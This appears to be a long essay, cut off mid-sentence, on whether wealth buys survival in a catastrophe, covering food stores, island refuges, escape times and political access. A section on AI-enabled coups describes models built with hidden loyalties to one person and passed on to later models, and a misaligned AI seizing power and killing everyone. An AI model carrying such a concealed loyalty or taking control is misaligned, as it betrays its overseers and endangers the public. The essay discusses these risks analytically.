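For most emergencies, the benefit of storing more supplies falls quickly as the store grows. A store gets its owner through any shortage that ends before it runs out, so an extra month of food helps only if the shortage ends during that extra month. Most blackouts end within days, so the second week of food is worth less than the first, and the second year is worth almost nothing.

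But a shortage that kills most of humanity can't be over in two weeks, because healthy adults take about two months to starve. Invented chances of the shortage ending in time, combined with the costs above, show the difference:

| Store | Cost | Chance that the shortage ends in time | Gain per extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $100 | 0% | None |
| One year | $1,610 | 40% | 26 points |
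| Ten years | $12,600 | 80% | 4 points |

In this example, the first hundred dollars barely improves the odds of survival, the next $1,500 improves them a great deal, and further years of supplies cost more for each point gained. Norman's advice is sensible for someone preparing for every kind of emergency, since mild ones are much more common, but two weeks of food is far too little for this catastrophe.

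Falling returns matter little to someone who can easily spend $12,600. If stored food kept its owner alive whenever the shortage ended before the food ran out, a rich person with ten years' supply would have a survival chance 80 percentage points higher than an ordinary person with two weeks' supply. The advantage would be 40 points over an ordinary person who had saved up for a year's supply. Theft, illness and bad water would reduce both figures. Norman's concern about readers' time also matters less for the rich, who can pay someone else to do the shopping.

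Farmland could keep a family fed after its stored food ran out. Without fertiliser or tractors, a hectare might produce a tonne or two of grain a year, enough for a family of four with some left for seed. A hectare would cost roughly $15,000 at average US prices. Fertiliser would raise the yield, but it is hard to rely on. The price of urea, a common fertiliser, more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and April 2026, according to the World Bank.

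A field would be a poor substitute for stored grain in a nuclear winter. Xia's team estimated that food production would fall by about 90% within three to four years of a war between the US and Russia, and much of the land in the far north would produce nothing. A family would need stored food until crops could grow again. In a long power failure with normal weather, the field could be useful from the first harvest, but someone would have to know how to plant, weed, dry and thresh a crop by hand. An investor who bought the land last year would probably depend on a neighbouring farmer, who would have less need of the investor.

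## Getting away: distance, warning time and closed borders

A home far from any city makes masks, thick walls and guards less necessary. A disease that spreads between people can only reach it if an infected person does, and fallout weakens as it travels. Armies have little reason to fight over an empty valley, and hungry crowds from the nearest city may never get there. Distance helps much less when supplies fail, because remote places usually depend on fuel and spare parts from elsewhere.

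A rich person can buy land in a remote place, an aircraft to get there and sometimes a passport to get in. They can also afford to leave early and stay away for months without a salary. But many people with very little money already live in remote places.

### The best islands

Turchin and Green's *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* describes an ideal refuge island several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, with fresh water, food, energy, a harbour and high ground in case of tsunamis. Between 100 and 1,000 people live there, enough to keep a community going but few enough to govern and quarantine. The island preferably has no airport, because aircraft spread disease.

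Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, is one of the most suitable of the 15 places Turchin and Green compare. It has 3,000 sheep and a scientific station with about 45 people. It has no airport, and a ship's round trip from Réunion takes 28 days, so a billionaire who waited for signs of trouble would struggle to get there in time. Turchin and Green also warn that an owner who flies to a private refuge during a pandemic may bring the infection along.

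Remoteness alone did not protect islands from the 1918 influenza. American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine and had no deaths. Western Samoa, a little over 100 kilometres away, let passengers land from an infected ship, and the disease killed about 19–22% of its people (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005, *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands*).

Islands also did better against COVID-19. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. Countries and territories that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had slightly fewer deaths than usual in 2020–2021.

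The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have ranked island nations for two kinds of catastrophe. Their pandemic study *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combines 14 national indices into a score from 0 to 1. For nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson took the worst case in Xia's models and asked which of 38 island nations could still produce 2,200 kcal per person a day. Only five could:

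| Country | Pandemic score | Food in the worst nuclear winter (kcal per person a day) | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.71 | 9,483 | Its alliance with the US could make it a target |
| New Zealand | 0.64 | 4,000 | It imports all its diesel |
| Iceland | 0.58 | 3,486 | It is far enough north to cool sharply |
| Vanuatu | Not in the top three | 3,146 | It has little industry |
| Solomon Islands | Not in the top three | 2,939 | It has little industry |

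The food figures come from an early version of the study, and some of the numbers changed during peer review. Boyd and Wilson also compared the islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, political stability and health security. Australia ranked first and New Zealand second, and both kept their places in the published version, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023).

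New Zealand's food supply is less secure than the table suggests. The dairy products it now exports could meet 142% of its people's calorie needs in the worst case. But the country has closed its only oil refinery and moves almost all its food by road. If fuel imports stopped, Auckland could run very short of milk even while farms had plenty. Crops might not make up the difference, since *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that New Zealand's current output of frost-resistant crops could not feed everyone there.

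A cyberattack on infrastructure would expose the same dependence on trade. Boyd and Wilson note that some major New Zealand banks keep important data abroad, so an attack overseas could affect them. Jehn and colleagues conclude that nowhere is safe from every kind of global catastrophe. Australia came up most often as a resilient country in their review of 152 documents, but they acknowledge that a small group of researchers wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Uruguay might do just as well but has received much less attention.

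### People who are already there

Someone who lives in New Zealand gets whatever protection the sea provides without paying for it. In an invented example, a catastrophe leaves 60% of New Zealanders alive but only 10% of Californians. A rich Californian who has an even chance of reaching New Zealand in time, and would then be as safe as the people living there, survives with probability

$$0.5\times 60\%+0.5\times 10\%=35\%.$$

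The rich Californian's odds of survival are 25 percentage points better than the neighbours' and 25 points worse than those of a nurse in Dunedin. In this case, being born in New Zealand improves the odds by 50 points, twice as much as being rich in California.

Beckstead's list of likely survivors includes submarine crews, isolated peoples and residents of remote places. The US Navy had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, typically with more than 100 people on each. A crew under water during an outbreak would be well protected until it needed food or a harbour. Places on board go to sailors as part of their job and can't be bought. The owner of a large yacht could wait out a few weeks of infection at sea, but the yacht would need a port sooner than a nuclear submarine would.

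Beckstead's count of isolated peoples is now out of date. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) lists at least 196 groups in ten countries, 95% of them in the Amazon. They know how to live without electricity, shops or money, and might be little affected if the rest of the world lost all three. But Survival International, which campaigns for their rights, says logging, mining and other threats could wipe out almost half the groups within ten years. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people, so a rich outsider who sought refuge with one of these groups could destroy it.

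Becoming a resident of a remote place is easier, at least before a catastrophe. Vanuatu, one of the five islands with enough food, has sold citizenship from roughly $130,000, which someone with several hundred thousand dollars in savings could afford. But citizenship doesn't include land, which belongs to customary owners, so a newcomer would have to lease a plot or rely on neighbours for food. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, say researchers still need to find out what residents think of their country becoming a refuge. Turchin and Green report that New Zealanders already resent rich foreigners who plan to flee there.

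### From California to New Zealand

Whether someone can reach a safer place depends on the warning time, the time between the first sign an individual can act on and the moment when acting no longer helps. Flying from San Francisco to Auckland takes about 13 hours, and everything else might take longer. These are rough guesses, in hours, for two people who both have the right to enter New Zealand:

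| Step | Owner of a long-range jet | Buyer of an airline ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the sign | 2 | 12 |
| Deciding to go | 6 | 24 |
| Finding a crew or a seat | 4 | 24 |
| Getting to the airport and boarding | 1 | 3 |
| Flying | 13 | 13 |
| Border checks and the drive to the house | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 79 |

The jet owner saves time by paying people to watch the news and keep the aircraft ready. The jet isn't much faster than an airliner, and a small one would have to stop for fuel in Hawaii and perhaps again further on. Finding a crew may take longer than four hours if the pilots want to go home to their families. Offering the families seats would help, just as it would help to house the guards' families in a bunker.

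If the deadline is a closing border, the jet changes the outcome only when the warning time is between about one and three days. Neither traveller arrives in time with less warning than that, and with more, the ticket buyer does too if the airline still has seats. If the deadline is an attack on California, being in the air by then may be enough. On these guesses, the jet owner takes off after 13 hours and the ticket buyer after 63.

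An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so nobody on this timetable would escape one. Beckstead doubts that even the officials with places in government bunkers would all reach them in time. Against a missile, a private shelter under the garden would be more useful than a jet, and already living in Auckland would be better than either.

A private jet is most likely to help in a crisis that builds over several days, but only while the authorities let it take off. On 11 September 2001, the United States grounded civil aircraft, including private jets, within hours of the first attack, and airliners did not fly again for two days. AI-driven attacks on air traffic control or fuel supplies could also keep a jet on the ground.

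A pandemic may give weeks or months of warning, but a "stealth" one could reach New Zealand, or the traveller, before anyone noticed it.

### March 2020

Rich people had plenty of time to get away from COVID-19. New Zealand closed its borders on 19 March 2020, according to Culture Trip's *Bunker Up*, eight weeks after China locked down Wuhan on 23 January.

Some people used the warning time to leave for New Zealand. The general manager of Rising S, a bunker manufacturer, said that a technology executive from New York reached his Rising S bunker there in March but couldn't remember how to unlock the door because he had never used it. The manager, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Day (2020), refused to name his client and had a commercial interest in the story. Mihai Dinulescu, the founder of a cryptocurrency start-up, left because he feared that borders would close. According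 to Futurism, he found the airport's international section almost deserted except for a fully booked flight to New Zealand. He was able to leave without a private jet because he had a ticket and was free to go.

After 19 March, citizenship or residence mattered more than money for getting in. New Zealand made exceptions, and in January 2021 it admitted Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, because his child needed hospital treatment. Officials could not process his application for investor residence while he was abroad, but they approved it within weeks of his arrival. Even citizens had to book a room in a quarantine hotel, and in 2021 the government began using a random queue to decide who could book.

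These cases are weak evidence about how often wealthy people got through, since those who failed had less reason to tell a reporter. They also come from a fairly mild pandemic. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* found that a full border closure could be worth its cost to an island nation if a new disease were severe enough. Governments might therefore close their borders much sooner in a pandemic that threatened to kill most people, and a traveller who counted on eight weeks could be far too late.

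### Buying the right to enter

New Zealand's "golden visa" gives residence to people who invest at least NZ$5 million (about US$3 million) for three years. Some have to spend only three weeks in the country. Approval in principle takes 25 working days on average, according to Business Standard's *New Zealand golden visa attracts American, Chinese investors, shows data* (2026). Applying before a crisis is much safer, because someone who had applied on the day of the Wuhan lockdown would have used up five of the eight weeks and still had to transfer the money.

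Revell (2026), in *Wealthy Americans look to New Zealand as demand for 'golden visas' booms*, reports more than 700 applications for New Zealand's golden visa in 14 months, over a third of them from Americans. Since March 2026, visa holders have also been able to buy or build a home worth at least NZ$5 million, according to Business Standard's *New Zealand golden visa*. The home and the investment required for the visa together cost about US$6 million, more than many rich people can afford. News Wire's *Golden visa rules tightened as New Zealand investor visa changes take effect* (2026) reports that officers can now refuse wealthy applicants who pass the usual character checks if their residence could harm the integrity of the immigration system.

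Peter Thiel got New Zealand citizenship, which is better than a visa. The Department of Internal Affairs' *New Zealand Citizenship of Mr Peter Thiel* (2017) shows that he applied in January 2011 and that a minister approved him on 30 June under a clause for exceptional circumstances. He became a citizen at a private ceremony in Santa Monica, California, that August. He had spent only 12 days in New Zealand, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Thiel appeals consent decision*. Such approvals are rare. Between 2012 and 2016, ministers used the clause 92 times, while the department received about 152,000 citizenship applications.

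Thiel bought a 193-hectare farm by Lake Wānaka, but his company failed to get permission to build a grass-roofed lodge there for up to 30 guests. The council refused in 2022, and the Environment Court rejected the company's appeal, as the Otago Daily Times' *Lodge’s fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails* reports. RNZ (2024) reported that the company had not appealed again. The plans describe a luxury lodge with a meditation building, and nothing in them shows that Thiel meant to shelter from a catastrophe there, but someone who does want to build a refuge could also be refused permission. Thiel could have avoided the problem by buying an existing house, and his passport would have been just as useful.

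### Leaving before there is any sign

A person who moves to New Zealand now needs no warning time. The move has a cost every year, though, and most years will pass without a catastrophe.

Nuclear war gives a rough idea of how much moving could help. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites estimates that put the chance of an accidental nuclear war at 1% a year, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. If living in New Zealand instead of California raised a person's chance of surviving such a war by 30 percentage points (an invented figure), moving would reduce their risk of dying in one by about 0.3 percentage points a year, with a range of 0.09 to 0.9. These figures cover all accidental nuclear wars, but AI would cause only some of them, and many might not kill most of humanity.

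A 60-year-old American man has a roughly 1.2% chance of dying in the next year. If moving to a valley 90 minutes from a hospital raised that risk by a quarter, it would cancel the 0.3-point gain. He would do better to live in Christchurch, which has good hospitals and is far from any likely war. Living far from a doctor would be much less risky for a healthy 30-year-old, but they might lose a career, a partner who didn't want to come, and the company of nearly everyone they knew.

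Money solves some of the problems of living somewhere remote. Someone who gave up work to move there and lived on $80,000 a year would spend $400,000 in five years, ignoring interest. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1% a year, it is about 5% over those five years, so the savings would probably run out before a war happened. A billionaire could stay for life and fly in specialists when necessary and friends to visit.

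Rich people can also leave whenever the news looks bad and come back if nothing happens. Most employees would lose their jobs if they left for a month on three false alarms in a year, while someone with a second home in Queenstown could treat the trips as holidays. Being able to leave on weak evidence may be more useful than a fast aircraft, because the early signs of a catastrophe will usually be ambiguous, and people who can't risk a false alarm have to wait for better evidence.

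### Mars

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, has long hoped that people could escape dangers on Earth by settling on Mars. In 2012 he explained this to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if AI didn't come too, since it could destroy the colony. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind after its founder told him that* (2023), which relays a New York Times report.

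Thiel told a similar story in June 2025, as UnHerd (2025) reports. In his version, Hassabis told Musk that "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars", and Musk went quiet. Thiel said Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political refuge in 2024 and concluded, "There's nowhere to go." The account is second-hand, and a conversation in 2012 can't by itself explain a change of mind twelve years later. In May 2025 Musk still told Fox News that settling Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival.

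Hassabis's objection is sound whatever Musk now believes. A radio signal reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, and a colony would need computers to run its air, water and power, so a hostile AI might be able to attack it by radio without sending a spacecraft. Mars would be a much better refuge from a pandemic, provided the colony no longer needed supplies from Earth. But nobody could flee there on short notice, because the journey takes six to nine months and the planets are well placed for a launch only about every 26 months.

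## Political access and influence

People who can't escape a catastrophe may still survive it through their connections. Contacts among officials, doctors or the heads of AI companies could help them get an early warning, a place in a protected facility, scarce medical treatment, or the favour of whoever ends up in charge. Some of these are easier to buy than others. Wealthy people can also fund work that makes the catastrophe less likely, which would protect them and everyone else.

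### Hearing about the danger first

Political donations seem to improve access to politicians and their staff. Kalla and Broockman worked with an organisation that asked 191 US congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials met the known donors three to four times as often. These were ordinary donors, so a billionaire would presumably do better. Donations may matter less in local government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public-records requests to towns and cities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). However, officials are legally required to answer such requests, unlike requests for meetings.

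In February 2020, paying members of a private club got a much franker warning about COVID-19 than the public did. On 27 February, when the US had 15 confirmed cases and President Trump was saying the virus would disappear, Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a private lunch that it was "probably more akin to the 1918 pandemic", according to WITF's *Intelligence chairman raised virus alarms weeks ago, secret recording shows* (2020). ProPublica's *Senator Dumped Up to $1.7 Million of Stock After Reassuring Public* (2020) reports that the host was a club of North Carolina businesses and organisations that charged up to $10,000 for membership and promised "interaction with top leaders". New Zealand did not close its borders for another three weeks, so a guest who believed Burr had time to travel there.

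Burr's warning mostly gave his audience a reason to believe bad news that was already public, which is still useful to people who would otherwise wait for better evidence. Two days before the warning, an official at the US public health agency had told reporters that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. Burr had sold shares in mid-February and said he had relied only on public news reports. The Associated Press found no indication that he had inside information, according to KFF Health News' *2 Republican Senators Sold Millions In Stocks While Still Downplaying Threat*, and prosecutors later dropped their investigation.

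Politicians may be less useful sources of early warning about an AI catastrophe than people closer to the first signs of it. An engineer at an AI company, or a nurse in the first hospital to fill up, could notice trouble days before a senator did. In a "stealth" pandemic, which spreads widely before anyone detects it, no contact could give early warning.

### Bunkers for people in office

At least nine countries, including the US, Russia, France and the UK, have "continuity of government" bunkers, meant to keep the state working through a nuclear war. The US spent billions of dollars on its network during the Cold War, and Beckstead cites a report that even members of Congress can't get the full details of it. Known sites include Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and Mount Weather in Virginia. Another, under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia, was kept ready for Congress until a journalist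 exposed it in the early 1990s.

The government assigns places in these bunkers by office. A junior congressman living on his salary had a bed in the bunker under the Greenbrier hotel, but the hotel's millionaire guests did not. Money can help someone win office, and Donald Trump is both a billionaire and president. But a donor rewarded with an ambassadorship in Europe would be far from a bunker in Virginia. An official's family may not get places. By one well-known account, Chief Justice Earl Warren handed back his bunker pass when he learned that his wife would not get one.

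Beckstead doubts that officials would get inside the bunkers in time, and the distances support his doubt. The Greenbrier is about 250 miles from Washington, a drive of four hours or more, and a missile would arrive far sooner. Mount Weather is only about 50 miles away, but an official would have to be close to a waiting helicopter when the alarm came. The bunkers are more useful in a slower crisis. On 11 September 2001, helicopters took congressional leaders to Mount Weather within hours of the attacks. The people who run such sites have also begun to plan for pandemic influenza.

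### Tests, vaccines and transplants

COVID-19 gave rich and well-connected people several chances to skip the queue. In March 2020, the Brooklyn Nets basketball team found a private laboratory to test all its players, and four had the virus. In the same week, emergency room staff told Robin Fraser, a 30-year-old with a fever, a cough and an autoimmune disorder, that they didn't have enough tests for her. Associated Press' *Celebrities get virus tests, raising concerns of inequality* (2020) reports both cases. Knowing whom to call mattered more than the price, since one Los Angeles clinic charged $195 to collect a sample at home. This advantage lasted only a few weeks, because private laboratories were quickly adding capacity.

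Vaccines were scarce for longer. Peru's president said that 487 people "took advantage of their position" to get the Chinese Sinopharm vaccine before the public could (CNN, *Hundreds of people were secretly vaccinated in Peru before official rollout*, 2021). They included Martín Vizcarra, who was president when he was vaccinated, as well as academic leaders, business executives and relatives, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Clinical trials were still under way, so they did not yet know how well the vaccine worked. Vizcarra still tested positive for the virus in April 2021.

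In the United States, wealthy people's early access to COVID-19 vaccines often came through hospital donations. Overlake, a hospital system near Seattle, emailed a vaccination booking code to about 110 people who had each given it more than $10,000, while its public booking site was full until the end of March. It shut the scheme down after a call from the governor's staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Playing favorites?* (2021). Axios' *Wealthy people are taking COVID-19 vaccines allotted for others* (2021) reports that wealthy clients in Los Angeles and New York offered private doctors donations of up to $25,000 in return for a dose. Some doctors refused. When a patient asked the physician Jeff Toll whether giving $25,000 to a Los Angeles hospital would help with getting in line, Toll said no, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

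*Corruption risks in COVID-19 vaccine deployment* (Saeed and Kohler, 2025) cites reports of political leaders and wealthy people jumping the vaccine queue in seven countries, including Argentina and Poland. Some of the experts interviewed for the paper thought corruption in the rollout was mostly "sporadic and opportunist". Secret cases are hard to count, so the true number may be higher.

An early dose would matter much more in a deadlier pandemic. Suppose an unvaccinated person had a 3% chance of dying each week. Someone who got a fully effective vaccine eight weeks before everyone else would avoid a risk of

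$$1-0.97^8\approx 22\%.$$

A good mask might remove most of the same risk for $50, without the help of a doctor willing to break the rules.

Organ transplants show how money affects access to something that is always scarce. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* (2024) pools eight studies and finds that the odds of getting a kidney are about a third lower for patients of low socioeconomic status, with a wider gap for kidneys from living donors. *Socioeconomic Differences in Navigating Access to Lung Transplant* (2025) covers 1,378 people on a waiting list for lungs. Patients from the poorest fifth of areas got transplants at about the same rate as those from the richest fifth, but died waiting at about twice the rate. Poorer patients were also less likely to reach the list at all, which means much of the inequality arose before organs were allocated.

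American patients may legally register at several transplant centres, which gives an advantage to those who can travel. The rule has drawn complaints about fairness since 1987, according to *Multiple center listing for organ transplantation in the United States*. Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, lived in California but received a liver transplant in Memphis in 2009.

Reporters, governors and county officials stopped some of the vaccine abuses. A catastrophe that killed most people might end that oversight, but it might also end the hospital's interest in donations. A minister's brother would then have a better chance of getting the last doses than a donor would.

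### Rulers who need nobody

Connections could matter most if a small group used AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how this might happen. They point out that every past ruler has needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the fighting, policing and administration, a leader would no longer have to persuade people to do it.

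The systems would also have to obey the leader rather than the law. A head of state or company could openly commission AI that was loyal to him personally. Or someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that armies and ministries later used, and that model might pass the loyalty on to models it helped build. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design. With that advantage, a group could take over existing armed forces, build its own, or help an elected leader remove the checks on his power one by one.

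Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with who would rule after a coup. A dictator with robot soldiers might keep everybody alive, so a coup would become an AI catastrophe only if the new rulers then killed most people or let them die.

Peter Frase, an American socialist writer, described a possible motive in *Four Futures* (2011), an essay he later expanded into a book. If machines do nearly all the work, resources are still scarce and a small elite owns the machines, he expects a society he calls "exterminism", a term he takes from the historian E. P. Thompson. Employers and workers have always had conflicting interests, but they have also needed each other. After automation, the owners can do without the workers, who still outnumber them and may want what they have. In such a world "the poor are merely a danger and an inconvenience", Frase writes, as quoted in Szetela's review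 of the book.

Frase describes the owners' options. They could share some of their wealth, but he thinks this would lead to ever larger demands. They could retreat to gated communities and private islands guarded by drones, but they would still fear the people outside. The last option is "the genocidal war of the rich against the poor". When Karlin asked him in *Futures Shaped by Automation and Catastrophe* how this might happen, Frase said people might die of neglect instead, through resource wars, disasters and untreated disease.

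Oxfam's *Book Review* notes that he borrows a comparison from the economist Wassily Leontief, who suggested that workers could be replaced as horses were after the engine arrived. The US had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. But unlike horses, workers can vote, have weapons and be related to the people who own the machines.

Scarcity is the weakest part of the argument. Machines that could replace nearly every worker could also produce a great deal of food. At the export price of wheat in April 2026, a year's calories for all 8.2 billion people would cost about $560 billion, roughly half a per cent of the world's yearly output. Few owners would need to save that much by letting people starve. Fear seems a likelier motive, because a group that had seized power illegally might worry that any large population would eventually rebel, though it would have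 less reason to worry if its robot army were stronger.

Oil states offer a rough test of how rulers treat people whose labour they don't need. Kuwait gives its citizens generous benefits, while most people in Equatorial Guinea have gained little from its oil. Neither government has used its oil money to get rid of its population, but both still need foreign workers and customers, which an owner of fully automated industry would not.

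### Friends and rivals of the new rulers

If a group did let most people die, its members and anyone they cared about would probably live. They might include a head of state, the head of an AI company, a few engineers who controlled the systems, and their families. A favourite cook or a billionaire who had paid for the data centres could also be among them. Many would be included because of their jobs, as with the bunker Sutskever promised his colleagues.

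Money is most likely to buy a group's favour before it seizes power, while it still needs chips, factories, votes or other people's silence. Afterwards, its machines could make or take whatever it wanted, so a rich supporter would have to rely on the group's gratitude.

A wealthy person might also look like a rival. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that government insiders removed about two-thirds of the 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A new dictator therefore has good reason to watch the people close to him, particularly those with their own private security forces, media companies or AI systems. Boris Berezovsky, a Russian tycoon who helped bring Vladimir Putin to power, fled abroad within a year of Putin's election. An ordinary person is much less of a threat, but that helps only if the rulers are choosing their victims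 rather than abandoning everyone.

An invented example shows when favour outweighs this danger. Suppose 10% of ordinary people survive, friends of the group survive with probability 90%, and rivals always die. If 5% of very rich people are friends, 10% are rivals and the group treats the rest like anyone else, their overall chance of surviving is

$$0.05\times 90\%+0.10\times 0\%+0.85\times 10\%=13\%.$$

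That is an advantage of 3 percentage points. It disappears only if there are eight rivals for every friend, because a friend gains 80 points while a rival loses only 10, the whole of an ordinary person's chance of survival. If half of ordinary people survived, a friend would gain only 40 points and a rival would lose 50, so wealth would be a disadvantage if there were equal numbers of each. In either case, a dentist with $3 million would probably be neither, and would have the same chance as the neighbours.

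The rulers' friends would also die if the rulers lost control of their own AI and it killed everyone. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that people attempting such a coup have to trust the AI, since they can't easily use humans to keep it in check. They may therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. If that happened in half of these coups and the AI then killed everyone, the 3-point advantage would shrink to 1.5 points.

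### Paying for prevention

Rich people can also try to make the catastrophe less likely. They can fund research on controlling AI or detecting pandemics, lobby for safety laws, or slow down a company they control. Prevention protects them even in catastrophes where masks and bunkers are useless.

The invented figures from the start can be used to compare the two kinds of spending. With a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in a person's lifetime, private preparation cuts the buyer's overall risk of dying in one by 1.2 percentage points. Prevention cuts everyone's risk by slightly less than it cuts the chance of the catastrophe, because 8.6% of ordinary people would have survived anyway. Multiplying the cut in risk by the number of people who benefit gives the expected number of lives saved:

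| What the money does | Cut in the buyer's own risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares one person | 1.2 points | 0.012 |
| Cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.999% | 0.0009 points | About 75,000 |
| Cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8.7% | 1.2 points | About 97 million |

A purely selfish buyer would choose preparation unless he could remove about an eighth of the world's risk, which almost no individual could do. Someone who cared even slightly about strangers would choose prevention if the money had the effect shown in the second row. That effect is very uncertain, because nobody can measure a change of one part in 100,000, and a badly chosen grant might increase the risk, for example by making AI more capable.

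Rich people could do better by acting together. If 1,000 billionaires each paid to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.0013 percentage points, the total reduction would be 1.3 points, and each would gain as much safety as from a private refuge. But each billionaire's payment would contribute only a thousandth of that gain, so a selfish billionaire would prefer to let the other 999 pay. Laws and taxes can solve this problem, which is one reason lobbying might achieve more than private grants.

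Some wealthy donors use their influence to oppose AI regulation. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that raised more than $100 million to fight rules it considered excessive. Its supporters argue that such rules would slow useful work and help China. If they underestimate the danger of AI, their spending could raise everyone's risk, including their own.

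The head of a leading AI company might have much more influence than any donor. Suppose the company accounts for a third of a 10% risk and could halve its share by slowing down. The total risk would fall to about 8.3%, which would benefit the company's owner more than the refuge in the table. But if competitors took more risks and restored four-fifths of the danger removed, the total would fall by only about 0.3 points. Slowing one company works much better if others slow down too.

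Most rich people can afford both private preparation and prevention. A mask and a year's food cost less than $2,000 and provide much of the protection available from private preparation. Someone with $20 million to spend could buy them and have nearly all of it left for prevention, whereas a place in a luxury bunker might use up the whole $20 million.

### Whether an escape plan makes people careless

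The people with the most influence over AI are also among those best able to buy a refuge. If they expect to survive, they may accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

In the example above, preparation reduces a person's chance of dying in a catastrophe from 91.4% to 79.4%, so their selfish reason for preventing one shrinks by about 13%. If a bunker owner wrongly believed that his bunker gave him a 90% chance of surviving, his selfish reason would shrink by 89%, although he would still probably die. Exaggerated advertising for bunkers could therefore do more harm than the bunkers themselves. Altman's remark that his own preparations would be no help if AGI went wrong suggests that he doesn't hold this false belief.

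Evidence on whether other kinds of protection encourage risk-taking is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety equipment in cars led people to drive more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied American seat-belt laws and found no sign of this effect. But a careless driver wearing a seat belt can still be hurt in his own crash, while the owner of a refuge might expect other people to suffer nearly all the harm from a catastrophe.

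Preparation could also have the opposite effect. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, an online forum post, describes telling people that AI might soon cause an apocalypse. They tended not to take it seriously, often because they thought anyone who really believed it would act differently. The post suggests that learning to live without electricity or supply chains would be an honest signal of concern, because it takes real effort. It also says that people might dismiss a "prepper" as a conspiracy theorist and take the warnings about AI even less seriously.

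Building a shelter is a weaker signal of worry when the owner is a billionaire. A $2 million shelter takes up 0.001% of a $200 billion fortune, the same share as $1 for someone with $100,000. Neighbours can reasonably conclude that the owner is only a little worried, or wanted the shelter for some other reason. Many owners also keep their shelters secret, which sends no signal at all. An AI researcher who gave up a large salary because of the danger would send a stronger one.

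A commenter on the post suggests that the best way to prepare might, in principle, be to invest in AI, get rich as it improves and buy protection later. The commenter refuses to do this because it would increase the danger to everyone, and considers it "massively immoral" to gain personally from a higher risk of human extinction. On the earlier figures, an investment that raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points would cause about 75,000 expected deaths, while the investor's refuge would save 0.012 expected lives. The size of the harm depends on the type of investment, because money for a new AI company can pay directly for faster development, while buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new cash.

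## Whether money and ownership would still count

An investor who hopes to get rich from AI and buy protection later will need somebody to honour the investment then. A share is an entry in a register, and a deposit is a bank's promise to pay. A deed to a distant farm is useful because a court will order trespassers off the land and the police will enforce the order. Most large fortunes consist almost entirely of such claims, which lose their value if the registers, banks and courts stop working.

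A claim can also become worthless because whatever it is a claim on has gone. Perfect records of who owns an airline are no use if the passengers are dead. A catastrophe that killed most of humanity would probably do both kinds of damage, and some assets would survive it much better than others:

| Asset | Whose cooperation it needs | What it is worth without banks, courts and registries |
|---|---|---|
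| Food, medicines, masks, tools | Nobody's | Useful until they run out, unless someone takes them |
| A house and field the owner lives on | The neighbours' | Useful for as long as the owner can hold them |
| Skills such as nursing or mending pumps | People who need them | Probably more than before |
| Friends and relatives | Theirs, if they survive | Uncertain, but some will help without payment |
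| Gold and cash | Someone with food to spare | Gold may recover when trade does, cash may not |
| Land and houses elsewhere | Police, and whoever is living there | Nothing, unless the owner can reach and hold them |
| Shares, bonds, deposits, cryptocurrency | Companies, banks, networks, buyers | Nothing, at least until someone restores the records |

One example of the problem is that guards may stop obeying once their pay is worthless. In a sudden catastrophe, the wealth that helps a person survive is roughly what they have already moved into the top rows of the table. By this measure, a teacher with a year's food and a good mask has more than a billionaire who has moved nothing.

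### Converting early

Wealth held in shares buys less food if the owner waits to sell until the danger is obvious. When many people get frightened at once, they sell shares and buy food, so share prices fall as food prices rise. If shares halve in value and food triples in price, a portfolio buys a sixth as much food as before. The owner may also be unable to sell shares or withdraw cash. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months when the First World War began, and in the summer of 2015 Greek depositors could withdraw only €60 a day in cash, however much they had in the bank.

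Converting early has a cost too, because a cellar full of rice pays no dividends. Keeping an amount $C$ in goods for $t$ years, when it could have earned a yearly return $r$, gives up

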